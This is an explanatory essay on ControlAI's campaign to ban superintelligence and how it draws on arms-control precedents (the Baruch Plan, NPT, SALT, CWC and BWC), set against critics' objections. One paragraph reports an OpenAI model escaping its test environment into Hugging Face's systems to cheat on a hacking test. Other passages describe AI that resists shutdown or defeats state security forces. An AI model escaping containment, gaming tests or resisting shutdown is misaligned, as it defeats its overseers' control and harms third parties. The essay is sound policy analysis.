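# ControlAI's use of arms control and nuclear precedents to argue for a superintelligence ban

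## ControlAI's campaign and the weapons treaties behind the comparison

ControlAI is a London-based campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system is publicly known to exist. The group wants countries to pass their own bans first and then make an international agreement. It argues that this is feasible because states have already agreed to restrict nuclear weapons. Allied groups make the same argument using the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

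### Aims and support

On its main web page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI argues that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that nobody has a method for containing or controlling it, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. It concludes that nobody anywhere should be allowed to build it, so a purely national law cannot be enough.

The same page defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A court would need something more definite. Under ControlAI's draft law for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to neutralise, get round or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on the system's size or benchmark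 scores.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, said in December 2025, in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, that the group had gained 100 UK supporters in a year. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. The statement these lawmakers signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it does not mention a ban. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the effort in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security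 threat?*, that success for her would be serious investment in the UK's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails.

In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, the Canadian supporters, who numbered more than 30 by mid-2026, call on their government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The phrase is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in his nuclear diplomacy with the Soviet Union.

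A letter of 11 September 2026 is a better measure of UK support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill against superintelligence and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI drafted the bill, which would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it three days before the letter under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and the government opposes this one.

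Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer who thinks this overstates the law, because copyright owners can bring a civil suit against a developer who copies their work, but the law does not prohibit training itself. Pressure on ministers continued into November, when Ben Lake, a Welsh MP and one of ControlAI's signatories, secured what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

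In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their own bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar set the maximum prison term at 20 years and liken it to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their definition of superintelligence is much wider than ControlAI's, since it covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

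Both bills would commit their governments to seeking an agreement with other countries. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". States have been drafting international agreements on dangerous technologies since 1946. Comparing them requires knowing what each one forbids, who checks compliance, and what happens to a state that breaks it.

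### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, no nation would make atomic bombs. A new International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material. It would license the harmless parts to others.

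The Authority's ownership was also meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any plant run by a national government would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the government intended to do with it.

Baruch wanted penalties for breaches to be fixed in advance and not subject to a veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can block the Council's decisions, and Baruch worried that a great power caught building bombs would veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union saw the veto as its protection against a UN in which the US and its friends had a comfortable majority.

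The two governments also disagreed about whether disarmament or control should come first. Under Baruch's terms, the US would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. It called for a treaty banning the weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish offenders under its own law, and the veto would remain. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never led to an agreement.

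### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, is at the opposite extreme from Baruch's all-powerful Authority. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins, except in types and quantities justified for peaceful purposes. They also may not have weapons or equipment for delivering such agents, and they had to destroy any prohibited items they already held.

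The treaty makes an exception for peaceful purposes because the same microbe can be used in a vaccine or a weapon. For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax for vaccine research, but a government that filled a bomb with it would break the treaty. Whether an activity is banned therefore depends on its purpose, which is much harder to observe than a missile.

The BWC has no inspectorate to check compliance, only a support office with a handful of staff. Since 1987, its members have exchanged yearly declarations on subjects including their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate unless a permanent member vetoes the investigation.

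### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids the spread of nuclear weapons but does not ban the weapons themselves. To do this, it divides its members into two groups. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 are "nuclear-weapon states": the US, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

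The treaty is a bargain between the two groups. The non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that have it commit to sharing equipment, materials and know-how. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states build them. All members also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

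The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Each non-nuclear member must sign a safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty, although each has voluntarily offered some civilian facilities for inspection.

An IAEA inspector works rather like an auditor, except that the stock is uranium and plutonium. The work goes roughly as follows.

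1. The state declares what it has: an opening inventory of its nuclear material, and the design of each facility that handles any. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The agency and the state then divide the site into "material balance areas", zones in which they can measure everything that enters or leaves.
2. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone, and the state reports every change to Vienna. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports and with those of whoever sent or received the material.
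3. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. Inspectors verify it by sampling. They count items and read serial numbers, weigh containers, and use radiation detectors to confirm that a can labelled as plutonium holds plutonium in about the stated amount. Some samples go to the agency's laboratories for chemical analysis.
4. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved or opened what the inspectors have already counted.
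5. The inspectors close the balance.

The last step rests on one line of arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should then have 520 kg, so if the measured closing inventory is 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some material sticks to pipes and every instrument has an error, so the figure is almost never exactly zero, even without theft. Inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. A 2 kg gap is unremarkable if the combined uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 1.5 kg, but it needs explaining if the uncertainty is 0.5 kg.

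The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is approximately the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. Its inspections aim to detect the loss of that much in time to react. That means within about a month for separated plutonium and about three months for spent reactor fuel, from which a state would first have to extract the plutonium.

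This accounting starts from material that a state has declared. To look for undeclared material and plants, the agency relies on the Additional Protocol of 1997, which most states have accepted. These states report more of their activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors may wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where a few particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium in the room.

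If the agency's 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help. The Council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force, again subject to the veto. A state may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

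### SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the US and the Soviet Union began in 1969, concerned the size of arsenals both countries already had. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers and capped the number on submarines. A second round ended in 1979 with a treaty that set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, but the US never ratified it.

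Each side checked the other's compliance without on-site inspections, using "national technical means" (the agreements' term). These were chiefly photographic satellites, along with radar and stations that picked up radio signals from missiles in test flight. The negotiators limited launchers partly because a satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine under construction but cannot count warheads in a bunker. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them.

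The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where either could raise a suspected breach and demand an explanation. If that government was not satisfied with the explanation, its only remaining remedy was to withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice and build more weapons itself.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has an inspectorate and a ban as complete as the one on biological weapons. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they had to declare and destroy their stocks and the factories that produced them. As with biological agents, whether a chemical is prohibited depends on its purpose, so members may use chlorine to treat water but not to fill shells.

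The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. Its inspectors watched countries destroy their declared stockpiles, and they also visit ordinary chemical plants. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely they inspect. The strictest controls apply to chemicals such as sarin, which have almost no use except as weapons, and the lightest to chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

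Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse, though it may protect unrelated secrets, for instance by shrouding equipment or logging off computers. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

When a state breaks the CWC, the assembly of member states can suspend that state's rights and recommend collective measures, such as sanctions. The gravest cases go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Each member must also make the forbidden acts a crime under its own law, so the ban applies to individuals as well as states.

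### Who is bound, and who checks

Only the NPT, among these treaties, sets different terms for different members, letting five states lawfully keep the nuclear weapons that the others have renounced. SALT bound two rivals and left both heavily armed. The BWC and the CWC each ban a whole class of weapons for every member on the same terms. Despite their different terms, the NPT and the CWC both have professional inspectors, while SALT relied on satellites and the BWC has no inspectors. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence for everyone, as the BWC and the CWC do for biological and chemical weapons, but it argues mainly from the nuclear agreements, which let the most powerful states keep their nuclear weapons.

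## How ControlAI argues from the precedents and what it proposes

The fullest recent version of ControlAI's argument is *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Miotti admits that competition with China is tense and that Washington has little interest in cooperation, but argues that a ban is "well within the reach of existing tools of statecraft". The argument has four premises, and a reader could accept some without accepting the others.

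### The four premises

Miotti argues that rivals have agreed to limits before and could do so again under a "trust but verify" regime "similar to how we have handled nuclear deterrence". Deterrence is an odd example, because it depends on each side keeping enough weapons to destroy the other, whereas a ban would leave nobody with a superintelligence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Reagan promoted with the same proverb, fits better. Under it, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed an entire class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

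Miotti also argues that states could enforce a ban because nobody can build advanced AI discreetly. Just as a country building a bomb needs uranium and large plants to turn it into weapons material, a company building a leading AI system needs huge numbers of specialised chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the designs come from one American firm, Nvidia. The data centres for these chips use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Miotti gives the example of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists followed its construction from 2024 to 2025 using free satellite images. Such images don't show what the computers inside are working on, so the example shows that inspectors could find these sites, but not that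 they could police them.

Miotti expects this advantage to fade. Physics largely fixes the amount of uranium in a bomb, but engineers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. Miotti warns that within a few years, the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and even terrorists might be able to build it. By ControlAI's own account, then, the comparison with nuclear material holds only for a limited time. This is why Miotti (2026) tells governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* not to wait for "another warning shot". Nuclear diplomats acted after such warnings. Baruch presented his plan after Hiroshima, and governments negotiated the NPT after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

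Miotti's next premise is that no government should want anyone, itself included, to build a technology capable of defeating every state's security forces. If so, a ban should be easier to agree on than nuclear disarmament, because no government would be giving up anything it wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make the same claim about motive, but with a condition. They write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, that a country would have no incentive to rush ahead if it "seriously understood" the danger.

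A great deal depends on that condition. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mathematical model of competing states, a moratorium serves a state's self-interest once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the model's other parameters. A much cruder calculation shows why governments might disagree about whether it is. Suppose a government would gain G from a superintelligence it controlled and lose L from one it did not, and thinks the probability of losing control is p. Building looks worthwhile if

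(1 − p) × G > p × L

At p = 50%, the government should hold back if the loss is bigger than the gain. At p = 1%, it should hold back only if the loss is more than 99 times the gain. Human extinction may well be that bad, but a government that believes its engineers have solved the problem will put p close to zero. The calculation also leaves out rivals. A government that expects another country to build superintelligence anyway cannot avoid L by holding back, so even a government that fears the loss needs some assurance that others will hold back too.

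Miotti uses the last premise to answer people who think such cooperation is impossible. He says that they said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, yet "there has been no nuclear detonation in conflict since 1945".

### What the record since 1945 can support

That reply confuses the spread of nuclear weapons with their use. The NPT deals with their spread, and it took effect only in 1970, so it can't explain why nobody used one in war during the 25 years before that, while the number of declared nuclear powers rose from one to five.

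ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) gives a less comforting account of the period. It lists near misses including the Cuban crisis of 1962; the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, which it says led Soviet leaders to fear an imminent strike; and a Norwegian scientific rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for a nuclear attack in 1995. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary who supports ControlAI's campaign, credits the world's survival to "a combination of statecraft, luck, and occasionally the narrowest of margins" in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on fear. They argue that even North Korea has not used its weapons because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war.

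Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding an attack throughout that time (0.99^81). The record is therefore consistent with either a very safe system or a fairly dangerous one and good luck. Near misses are a reason to suspect the system was dangerous, although historians still argue over how close Able Archer came to war.

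The number of nuclear states would have been better evidence for Miotti. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. In *Article I* of the annotated model treaty on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number down. They also note the treaty's failures with India, Pakistan and Israel, which got the bomb without joining, and North Korea, which got it after joining and then leaving.

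This record supports the modest claim that governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades, even when well-informed people expect them to fail. The NPT probably helped, along with alliances and pressure from the superpowers. But a superintelligence ban that worked only as well as the NPT would let several countries build superintelligence. ControlAI thinks the world might not survive even one superintelligence, though it has so far survived nine nuclear powers.

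### Instruments and agents

ControlAI bases that fear on a difference between the two technologies. Miotti describes nuclear weapons as tools and superintelligent systems as "agents able to pursue their own objectives". Browne calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent". It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to do all three.

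Miotti and Browne think this difference makes a ban more necessary, even if it weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. States want nuclear weapons because they can threaten enemies with them, which is why the NPT had to offer non-nuclear states something in return for forgoing them. If nobody can command a superintelligence, its owner can't use it to threaten enemies. Building one would just add another dangerous actor to the world, and the builder could be among its victims.

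Deterrence also works on people, since a leader who expects retaliation has a reason not to launch, and a bomb in a silo does nothing until somebody gives an order. Miotti argues that the entire international security system assumes this kind of human control. Nobody knows whether a threat of retaliation would restrain a superintelligence, or whom a government would threaten. SALT could safely leave thousands of existing missiles in place because their owners controlled them. If superintelligence becomes dangerous as soon as it exists, a cap on numbers or a promise not to use it comes too late, so governments have to forbid building it.

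Browne adds a comparison with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He argues that AI scientists cannot offer an equivalent calculation, and that many of them warn they see no technical way to control systems more intelligent than humans.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on governments believing Browne's description. Those that do have a reason to want a ban whether or not anyone ever controlled nuclear weapons. If a government rejects the description, it will see superintelligence as an instrument more useful than any nuclear weapon, and it would face the incentives that produced the nuclear arms race. The precedents are most relevant to governments between these positions, which are worried enough to negotiate but do not trust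 one another to stop.

### One laboratory and a compute cap

ControlAI's leader, Miotti, initially proposed restricting advanced AI rather than banning it completely. In October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would outlaw such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the laboratory's research. The stated aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

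MAGIC closely resembles Baruch's Authority because both proposals reserve the dangerous work for one international body. Anyone else who does that work breaks the rules, whatever their intentions. The three authors themselves compare MAGIC with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and with the Manhattan Project, whose secrecy they admire. They also take from the IAEA the idea that members should be able to check one another's compliance.

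Baruch's Authority would have controlled the atomic industry from mining onwards, but MAGIC would leave most AI alone, including systems for medical imaging and fraud detection. Cloud-computing companies would block oversized training runs. The MAGIC paper argues that this is practical because these companies already track how much computing their customers use. It sets aside whether governments would agree to any of this, although Baruch's plan failed because they did not agree.

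To separate MAGIC's work from everyone else's, Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, recommended a cap on compute, the computing power that goes into training an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total for a training run is roughly

number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

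Miotti set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, which the paper described as around the size of ChatGPT. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of peak would reach the cap in about 29 days.

Only MAGIC could exceed the cap. Miotti also proposed a lower "danger threshold", above which developers would have to give regulators positive evidence that their system was safe. This requirement borrows from nuclear power regulation, where the operator has to make the safety case before building. Miotti acknowledged that AI experts did not yet know how to produce such evidence.

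*Taking control* also proposed that the US or the UK impose a national cap first, and that most of the major AI powers sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley summit. States that refused would have faced export controls on advanced chips, and members would have had access to MAGIC's expertise, but no such treaty followed.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) presents a treaty text ready for signing and acknowledges taking principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another proposed AI treaty. Some clauses follow the NPT closely.

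| | NPT | Miotti's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the technology | Five states may keep nuclear weapons | No state may develop or hold AI above the cap |
| Arms race | Members must negotiate in good faith to end it | Nearly the same wording, applied to AI |
| Checking | Non-nuclear members must accept IAEA inspections | Members report their own chips and negotiate over an inspection agency |
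| Review conferences | Every five years | At least once a year |
| Leaving | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events jeopardise supreme interests | Six months' notice, on the same grounds |

The draft differs most from the NPT in treating every member alike, as the chemical convention does. It provides for a yearly conference because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, and Miotti therefore expected members to lower the thresholds over time. The new agency could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

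Miotti left verification largely for later. The NPT could rely on the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old when the NPT came into force, but no such agency exists for AI. The draft treaty would take effect after two ratifications, so members could be bound by the cap before anyone had the right to inspect them.

### From Cold War lessons to a prohibition

ControlAI returned to this history in August 2024 with *Cold War to Code War*, which drew separate lessons from the Baruch Plan and SALT. ControlAI took the Baruch Plan's failure as a sign that governments resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and concluded that a future agreement should make the sacrifice less politically painful. It called the power that states give up in arms control "largely symbolic", which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's refusal to give up its veto in 1946.

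ControlAI found a more hopeful example in SALT, where bitter rivals had built some trust by checking on each other. To serve the same purpose for AI, it suggested shared technical standards, shared code repositories and outside audits. These need much more cooperation than SALT's methods. A spy satellite needs no permission from the country below, whereas an auditor has to be let in and a repository contains only what its contributors put there. ControlAI also kept the early nuclear plans' promise to support peaceful uses, so that every member would have a stake in the agreement.

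*A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer ControlAI plan with Miotti as lead author, divides the work into phases. Phase 0 consists of national laws and institutions intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They include licences for training powerful systems and a ban on AI that improves other AI. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states or because of a rogue developer. The plan proposes a supervisory commission, a tribunal and a joint laboratory called GUARD. In Phase 2, humanity would develop the science needed for powerful AI that remains under human control.

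GUARD keeps MAGIC's central idea of doing the most dangerous research in one shared institution. The commission would supervise members somewhat as the IAEA does. But the order of events is closer to Gromyko's counter-proposal than to Baruch's plan, because countries would ban the dangerous activity before a complete system of international control existed.

By June 2026 Miotti was asking for a simpler agreement with a stricter rule. Under the Persuasion essay's proposal, each member would prevent the development of superintelligence on its own territory. The proposal has no shared laboratory or FLOP limit. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The export controls have a nuclear precedent in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test to keep sensitive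 equipment out of weapons programmes.

The NPT promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and the 2023 proposals promised members a share in the benefits of safe AI. The 2026 essay drops this kind of bargain, so a state that gives up superintelligence gets only the assurance that others are giving it up too. That is enough if Miotti is right that no country has an interest in building it. A government that does want superintelligence would face threats under the proposal and receive no compensation.

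### Chemical, biological and other comparisons

ControlAI's public case relies mostly on nuclear precedents, but its early work also refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti published the 2023 draft treaty, which acknowledges that convention, under the name of Conjecture, an AI company. *Taking control*, which carries the names of both ControlAI and Conjecture, presents the treaty as part of its plan. Neither the 2024 post on the Cold War nor the Persuasion essay uses the Chemical or the Biological Weapons Convention.

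The MAGIC paper mentions biological weapons once, as a hazard that governments can regulate without anyone having to build it first, but does not discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. It gives more weight to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In November 2025, a caption in *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), published in TIME, described the ozone layer's recovery as an example of the world stopping an existential threat by acting together quickly. In February 2026, Miotti discussed tobacco regulation as another comparison on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

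The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that also wants a ban, draws more directly on the other weapons treaties. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), MIRI researcher Aaron Scher cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol to argue that governing AI by treaty would not be unprecedented. But MIRI used the nuclear precedent when drafting its own agreement. The article that prohibits superintelligence follows Article I of the NPT, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

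## Why critics doubt that weapons treaties are a guide to AI

Most critics of the nuclear comparison discuss it in general rather than responding to ControlAI, and some of them fear superintelligence as much as ControlAI does. In June 2023, after industry leaders and scientists had likened AI's danger to that of nuclear war, Afina and Lewis complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison was skewing the debate over regulation. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on AI's social and economic impact, is an exception because he responded to Miotti by name in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026.

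### A general technology in private hands

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a broad case against the analogy in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point out that the bomb is the nuclear application governments care about most, and that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses across the whole economy, most of them unconnected with weapons. Uranium and plutonium are also "excludable", meaning their holders can keep them from others, and nobody can make a bomb without them. Horowitz and Kahn deny that AI chips are comparable. Smugglers have carried advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A trained model is software, so anyone who obtains one can copy it.

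Some critics also argue that a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They allow that superintelligence might be different, because it could give its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Someone who expects superintelligence can therefore accept their view of ordinary AI and still find the bomb a fair comparison on this point.

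Ownership is another difference. States developed nuclear weapons and guarded them closely, but private companies do most AI research. This was the first difference participants raised at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable on the two technologies, according to FAS (2026). Eoin McNamara, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, adds that the US military now depends heavily on civilian innovation, which gives Washington a military reason not to regulate AI firms too strictly.

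Private ownership alone does not rule out a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention also governs a large private industry. But chemical companies had little wish to sell sarin, and the convention let them go on making nearly everything else. A superintelligence ban would forbid what some AI companies say they exist to do. Miotti himself quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the company as "a superintelligence research company". Far more money is also at stake than in earlier bans. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher puts the market for ozone-destroying CFCs at around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, and the value of Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's share value exaggerates the gap, but it is still very large.

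Kaplan disputes the danger itself, arguing that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement always runs into limits, and that AI systems have no goals except the ones people give them. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for a way to cheat on a hacking test. The model then finished the test and reported its results, which Kaplan takes as proof that it had no aims of its own. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to attack, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even so, Kaplan's argument is not very reassuring, because the model picked Hugging Face as a target itself, and a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

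Kaplan makes a stronger argument when he asks what exactly Miotti would ban. No test distinguishes today's systems from superintelligent ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not. Kaplan concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

ControlAI answers that it objects to a small part of AI. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects even a ban on new data centres in the US, on the grounds that it would not stop superintelligence and would amount to unilateral disarmament. This answer is good on ControlAI's aims but weaker on its methods. Its draft UK bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state's defences, which nobody can test until the system exists. A ban that takes effect earlier has to rely on a proxy, such as training compute, and any proxy will cover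 some harmless work.

Scher accepts this. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and wants to brake now because nobody knows where the edge is. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore prohibit large training runs and restrict AI research, although people could keep using existing models. Kaplan describes a workable ban in order to argue against one, but MIRI's proposal is close to what he describes.

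A different reply is that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are unlike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from the Baruch Plan to power-station safety. It finds that researchers often use the analogy in ways that don't require the technologies to be closely similar. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some look for mistakes to avoid. Others cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments have taken equally bold ideas seriously.

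Hatz searched for work that uses nuclear history to recommend something for AI, and excluded papers that made no recommendations. Most of the 43 papers therefore come from people who already thought the comparison worth making, so the review is better evidence of how they use it than of how often it misleads. The nuclear comparison does support ControlAI in one respect. Governments once discussed handing the atomic industry to an international body, so a superintelligence ban is not too outlandish to discuss. But Miotti also claims that a ban is feasible, and for that claim the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter, because a method that works on uranium may fail on software.

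Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, suggests that the nuclear model may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire, and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to acquire, Vermeer suggests looking at the rules on genetic engineering instead. If Miotti is right that superintelligence will become cheaper to build, it will move from Vermeer's first category into the second.

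### Whether restraint suits the great powers

Even if AI were just like uranium, the great powers would still have to want a treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, argue that self-interest explains both the failure of the Baruch Plan and the relative success of the NPT. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Even after scrapping its bombs, the US would still have had scientists who knew how to make more. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

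By the time of the NPT, each superpower could destroy the other, and neither stood to gain from more countries getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the two as tacit partners in the negotiations, which started in earnest in 1965. The treaty required little of either, since both kept their arsenals. Even so, McNamara notes that the treaty came into force about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. Miotti thinks governments may have only a few years to stop superintelligence.

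Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like and what they would gain from collective restraint. China could easily see a superintelligence ban as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Everyone would stop at once, but the US would have the strongest models and the best access to chips. Miotti sees an advantage in the chip supply chain being "controlled by Western countries and like-minded democracies". That control would help with enforcement, but it also gives China a reason to distrust the offer.

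James Lewis (2026) is just as doubtful in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The article is about agreements to stop people designing pathogens with AI, but his conditions apply to any AI treaty. The parties must see the same threat and agree that they need to act on it. American and Soviet leaders did, he argues, because they remembered the Second World War and had just been through the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks China seems to believe it can manage AI's risks without pausing. He also suspects it might join talks to slow the US down, since in past negotiations on conventional arms it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

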